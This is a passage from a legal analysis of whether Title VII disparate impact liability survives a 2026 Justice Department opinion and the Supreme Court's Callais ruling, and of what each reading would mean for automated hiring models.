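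OLC reads the safeguards in this passage as the outer limit of what the Constitution allows. Supporters of disparate impact can answer that the Court accepted liability without intent, subject to those safeguards. Kennedy's wording supports that answer. He wrote that defendants may keep a policy if they can "prove it is necessary to achieve a valid interest", which requires more than showing that the policy is rational. He then wrote that disparate impact liability "also plays a role in uncovering discriminatory intent", and the "also" implies that it has another purpose.

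### *Louisiana v. Callais* and the voting law

In 2026, the Court had a chance to reconsider another rule based on effects, in section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Section 2 forbids racial discrimination in voting. In 1980, four justices read it to cover only intentional discrimination. Congress responded in 1982 by extending it to voting practices with racially discriminatory results, but stated that no group has a right to seats in proportion to its population. Courts then used section 2 to require some states to draw districts in which minority voters formed a majority.

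Louisiana's 2022 congressional map had one majority-Black district. After a federal judge held that the map probably violated section 2, the legislature added a second, and other voters sued because the legislature had used race to draw it. This put Louisiana in much the same position as New Haven. On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Louisiana v. Callais* that the new map was unconstitutional. The Court said that complying with section 2 could justify using race, but that section 2, properly interpreted, had never required the second district.

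Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a state violates section 2 only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". A court need not find that the legislators actually had a racial motive. Alito's example of such circumstances is a state whose map-drawing algorithm produces many maps with majority-minority districts, and which cannot give a legitimate reason for rejecting them all. Claimants must offer an alternative map, drawn without using race as a criterion, that meets all the state's lawful goals "just as well", including the goal of helping a political party.

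The majority gave two reasons for this interpretation. First, Section 2 protects a minority voter's "opportunity" to elect a preferred candidate, which the majority understood as whatever chance the state's lawful criteria happen to give any voter. Second, Congress passed the Act to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bars only intentional racial discrimination in voting, and the majority reasoned that this enforcement power did not allow Congress to ban mere disparate impact. Justice Elena Kagan, in a dissent that Banks and colleagues quote, accused the majority of converting "an effects test, as commanded by Congress, into a purpose test".

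On 2 June 2026, the Supreme Court let Alabama use a congressional map that a lower court had blocked (*Allen v. Milligan*). The unsigned order was temporary, and three justices dissented. But the majority said *Callais* had resolved a tension between voting claims and "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues say a majority of the Court had never before used that phrase approvingly. A week later, OLC's opinion on Title VII quoted the majority's sentence about *Callais*, replacing the reference to voting claims with a bracketed reference to disparate impact claims.

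### OLC's three corrections

Andrea Lucas, the chair of the EEOC, had asked in February whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional as her agency applies them. OLC answered that they are not, but it did not conclude that section 703(k) itself is void. Under a principle called *constitutional avoidance*, a court that doubts whether a statute is constitutional should adopt another reading if one is fairly possible. OLC proposed such a reading, with three corrections to the EEOC's approach:

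1. An employer establishes business necessity by showing that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". Only an irrational or arbitrary practice, with no plausible connection to the job, can create liability.
2. The claimant must show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. She must allege facts supporting this in her complaint and prove it later.
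3. The claimant must give specific evidence of an available alternative that has a smaller disparate impact and serves the employer's purpose equally well, taking account of cost and other burdens.

OLC considers all three essential. It would presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school diploma requirements are job related. It would not let an employer count a racially diverse workforce as a business purpose.

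The corrections turn disparate impact into evidence of likely intent. If a practice serves a plausible purpose, OLC reasons, the employer probably adopted it for that purpose. If the employer refuses an alternative that has no downside, it becomes more likely that the employer wants to keep the disparity. Refusing an alternative does not support that inference if the alternative costs more or works less well, or if its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable".

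The first correction is hard to reconcile with the third. If only irrational practices can create liability, an employer with a rational practice should win even after refusing an equally good alternative. But OLC also treats such a refusal as grounds for a strong inference of discrimination. Its reasoning makes most sense if a plausible purpose normally protects an employer, but not when the employer has refused an alternative with no disadvantages.

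OLC also objects to the EEOC's guidelines on validating tests. It counts 34 essential documentation requirements for a study of criterion validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity. It adds that an employer may not know whether it needs a study until it has compared its results by race. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, especially for small employers, but the EEOC could require less documentation without changing what an employer has to prove.

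### The test of *Griggs* and the 1991 Act

*Griggs* is a serious problem for OLC because the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. OLC replies that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests showed at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. OLC also points out that Chief Justice Burger referred to Aesop's fable of the stork and the fox, in which the host serves food in a dish the guest cannot use. OLC says the host knew and wanted the result.

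Burger used the fable to make a different point. He wrote that Congress required the vessel to be one that "all seekers can use", which concerns the vessel, not the host's motive. OLC's first correction would probably also have changed the result in *Griggs*. Duke Power hoped to improve its workforce generally, which is a plausible business purpose, and OLC would presume that diploma requirements are job related. The suspicious timing might support a disparate treatment claim, but the lower courts had already rejected the evidence of intent.

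Ohio Employer Law Blog's *DOJ's attack on disparate impact gets Title VII exactly backwards* (2026) defends the older understanding that disparate impact doctrine exists to remove neutral rules that create unnecessary barriers. The Court's descriptions of the doctrine support this. In *Teamsters*, immediately after a sentence that OLC quotes, the Court wrote that a disparate impact claim does not require proof of a discriminatory motive. In *Ricci* itself, Kennedy described disparate impact as covering some practices "that are not intended to discriminate".

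The wording Congress adopted in 1991 is even harder to reconcile with OLC's reading. Under section 703(k), liability depends on whether a practice "causes a disparate impact" and whether the employer can justify it. The section does not mention motive, although the same Act added the motivating-factor rule in section 703(m). When Congress allowed damages for intentional discrimination, it excluded "an employment practice that is unlawful because of its disparate impact". If disparate impact were only a way of proving intent, every successful claimant would have shown probable intent, and denying all of them damages would be odd.

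OLC's low standard for business necessity has the least support. Title VII requires an employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job related, which it defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. Presuming that tests are job related would shift part of that burden to the claimant. Even *Wards Cove*, which Congress thought too favourable to employers, held that "a mere insubstantial justification" was not enough. Justice White wrote in *Washington v. Davis*, which OLC relies on for the constitutional rule, that showing some rational basis for a practice does not satisfy Title VII.

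The other two corrections are closer to the statute. Section 703(k) already requires claimants to identify a practice and prove that it caused the disparity. Claimants who rely on an alternative already have to prove that one exists. But OLC appears to require an alternative in every case, whereas the statute joins the two routes to liability with "or", so a claimant can win without offering an alternative if the employer fails to justify its practice.

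OLC's best textual argument is that Congress never defined "business necessity". Appeals courts disagree about how strict the standard is, so a judge worried about the Constitution could choose a more lenient version. That choice would still fall well short of making liability depend on likely intent.

### Whether the law forces employers to discriminate

In *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*, Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson argue that OLC has misdescribed how the law works and invented a conflict with equal protection (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact*, 2026). OLC calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". Kim and Johnson reply that Title VII does not require proportionality, and that OLC offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate.

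Title VII's text supports them on proportionality. Section 703(j) states that nothing in Title VII requires an employer to give any group preferential treatment because of a racial imbalance. An employer whose rule has an impact ratio of 0.70 can keep it indefinitely if it is job related and necessary and no equally good alternative exists. If the rule is unjustified, the employer can drop it for everyone and has no duty to reach any particular ratio afterwards.

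Whether employers feel pressure to discriminate is a factual question, and OLC's main example is New Haven. The city discarded a test because of race and then lost under Title VII, so the statute punishes the conduct it supposedly compels. OLC argues that this only shows how strong the pressure is, since the city had no good evidence that keeping the test would have made it liable. That is a fair point, because employers respond to the lawsuits they fear as well as those they would lose. But one city's decision is weak evidence about employers in general.

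Lenders provide better evidence for the first step of the constitutional argument. Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed staff who said that legal risk made their firms measure disparities, and some firms chose between finished models by comparing racial gaps. But those models did not use race, and the same formula applied to everyone. Whether the lenders discriminated depends on the second step, which *Ricci* only partly supports. Kennedy condemned the city's decision to discard the results of a completed test, but allowed employers to consider racial effects when designing one.

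The case against disparate impact liability therefore depends heavily on whether a race-neutral change made to reduce a racial gap counts as discrimination. If it does, a court that orders an employer to replace an unjustified rule because of its racial effects is ordering discrimination. If it does not, the law mostly encourages lawful changes, and Title VII already forbids quotas and separate cut-offs.

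The Supreme Court may soon address part of that question. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the justices agreed on 19 October to hear a case about four selective schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The district holds a lottery for students who do well enough on standardised tests, but students at more affluent schools, where Asian American students are concentrated, need higher scores to enter it. A parents' group says the district designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students.

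Lower courts dismissed the parents' case because Asian American students still won places at a higher rate than their share of applicants would predict. The justices will decide whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove that a race-neutral policy intentionally discriminated against it. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that the ruling could affect disparate impact in employment. A victory for the parents would make it easier to challenge race-neutral policies adopted for racial reasons, but it would not decide whether Congress can require employers to justify unintended effects.

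Kim and Johnson also argue that Congress had the power to pass section 703(k) under the Commerce Clause, which lets it regulate interstate business, as well as under the Fourteenth Amendment. This weakens the comparison with *Callais*, because the limit on Congress's power to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment does not apply to a commercial regulation of private employers. That limit could matter more when a worker seeks back pay from a state, because Congress needs the Fourteenth Amendment to override a state's immunity from such suits. But the Commerce Clause would not make section 703(k) constitutional if the section compelled racial discrimination, since Congress may not use any of its powers to do that.

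### Why the Court may still agree with OLC

Banks and colleagues oppose OLC's position but think the Supreme Court may move towards it. In cases about college admissions and government contracts, the Court has stopped distinguishing between uses of race that reinforce inequality and those that reduce it. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to consider racial effects. If that instruction could not justify Louisiana's second majority-Black district, they doubt that disparate impact law, whose foundations are less certain, will fare better.

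They think the Court could either strike down the disparate impact provisions or reinterpret them to require intentional discrimination, as it did in *Callais*. Either way, they think, unintended harm would no longer justify attention to race. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, also considers Scalia's question ready for the Court to decide, and describes the Court as very different from the one that decided *Ricci*.

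The prediction is plausible, but Title VII is clearer than the comparison suggests. Section 2 uses the phrase "less opportunity", and the majority in *Callais* spent several pages working out what that means. Section 703(k) refers explicitly to disparate impact and assigns the burdens of proof. A court would have to depart much further from the text of Section 703(k) than from that of Section 2 to make it a test of likely intent. The justices might therefore have to either leave Section 703(k) largely alone or strike it down, and striking it down would be a bigger step than they took in *Callais*.

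In a 2003 article, the legal scholar Richard Primus asked whether equal protection forbids disparate impact statutes. OLC cites the article for the constitutional concerns and for the phrase "evidentiary device", but Banks and colleagues note that Primus concluded the statutes are constitutional.

OLC's opinion does not bind courts, and Kim and Johnson add that it deserves no special weight outside the executive branch. Lower courts have to follow *Griggs* until the Supreme Court overrules it. In its briefing *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns employers that they can still be liable and expects defendants to use OLC's arguments in court. Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, called the opinion "legally flawed" and said it could mislead employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

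The disparate impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* continued after the OLC opinion came out, and Judge Lin's ruling of 22 June did not decide whether the opinion is right. The opinion has more immediate influence at the EEOC. According to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*, it will probably make it harder for employees who file charges there to pursue claims.

### What each reading means for an automated decision

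The three possible outcomes would treat the hypothetical employer differently:

| What the employer did | Disparate impact as courts have applied it | OLC's reading | If the Court struck down liability for unintended racial effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the three-year rule without checking whether it predicts performance | Probably liable | Probably not liable, since continuous work could plausibly suggest reliability | Liable only if the claimant proves intent |
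| Used a well-validated model with no known alternative | Not liable | Not liable | Liable only if the claimant proves intent |
| Refused an equally accurate model with half the gap and no extra cost | Liable | Probably liable | The refusal is evidence of intent, but may not be enough |
| Refused a work sample that would cost $28,000 | Depends on how much extra cost the court will accept | Probably not liable | Liable only if the claimant proves intent |

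OLC's first correction would protect almost every competently built predictive model. A learning algorithm keeps features because they help predict the target, so the model's owner can nearly always call a feature "helpful". This would be true even of a feature that had a correlation of only 0.02 with performance and produced most of a large racial gap. If courts applied the same standard to home loans, the lender that scores borrowers by district would also have an easy defence, because default rates differ between districts.

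Most disputes about software would then depend on whether the claimant can produce an alternative. Predictive models seem well suited to such a test because developers can build many models with similar accuracy. Alito made a similar point about voting, where computers let claimants generate huge numbers of maps and find a better one if it exists. But voting claimants can use public census figures and election results, while job applicants usually have neither the employer's data nor its model. The *Mobley* plaintiffs, for example, could not get Workday's bias tests or its customers' applicant data. A claimant might therefore be unable to produce an alternative even if the employer could find one quickly.

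OLC would also give the employer the benefit of any reasonable doubt about an alternative. Suppose the employer's model gets 9,000 of 10,000 test cases right, and the claimant's gets 8,990 right with half the racial gap. If the two models disagree on 400 cases, a difference of ten could easily be due to chance. A court applying a practical standard could find the models equally effective. Under OLC's approach, the employer could keep its own model by arguing that this is debatable.

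Courts could make the claimant's task harder still by borrowing another rule from *Callais*, which bars claimants from using race as a criterion when drawing an alternative map. An expert could then offer a model built without race but not one trained to reduce the racial gap. It is less clear whether the expert could build a thousand race-blind models and pick the one with the smallest gap.

An employer that never looks for alternatives is less likely to have refused one, so OLC's reading would also weaken the incentive to test. A worker or civil rights group could counter this by proposing a specific alternative to the employer, with evidence of its cost and performance.

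OLC's reading would also reduce what employers may do voluntarily. *Ricci* allows an employer to take race-based action to avoid disparate impact if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable. If a plausible purpose protected the three-year rule, the employer would rarely have that evidence. It could still replace the rule with a work sample because the sample measures ability better, but it could not easily defend a change made because of race.

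The constitutional argument affects some protected traits more than others. OLC leaves age claims aside because courts review age classifications less strictly than racial ones, so the age claims in *Mobley* do not depend on this dispute. Disability claims rest on a separate statute, and courts do not apply the strictest constitutional test to disability either. Sex falls in between because courts review sex classifications more strictly than age classifications but less strictly than racial ones.

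The Supreme Court's reasoning would also matter for state law. If the Court adopted OLC's reading of Title VII, New York and Illinois could still enforce their own rules against unintended effects. If it held that the Constitution forbids liability for unintended racial effects, those state rules could also be struck down, because the equal protection guarantee binds the states.
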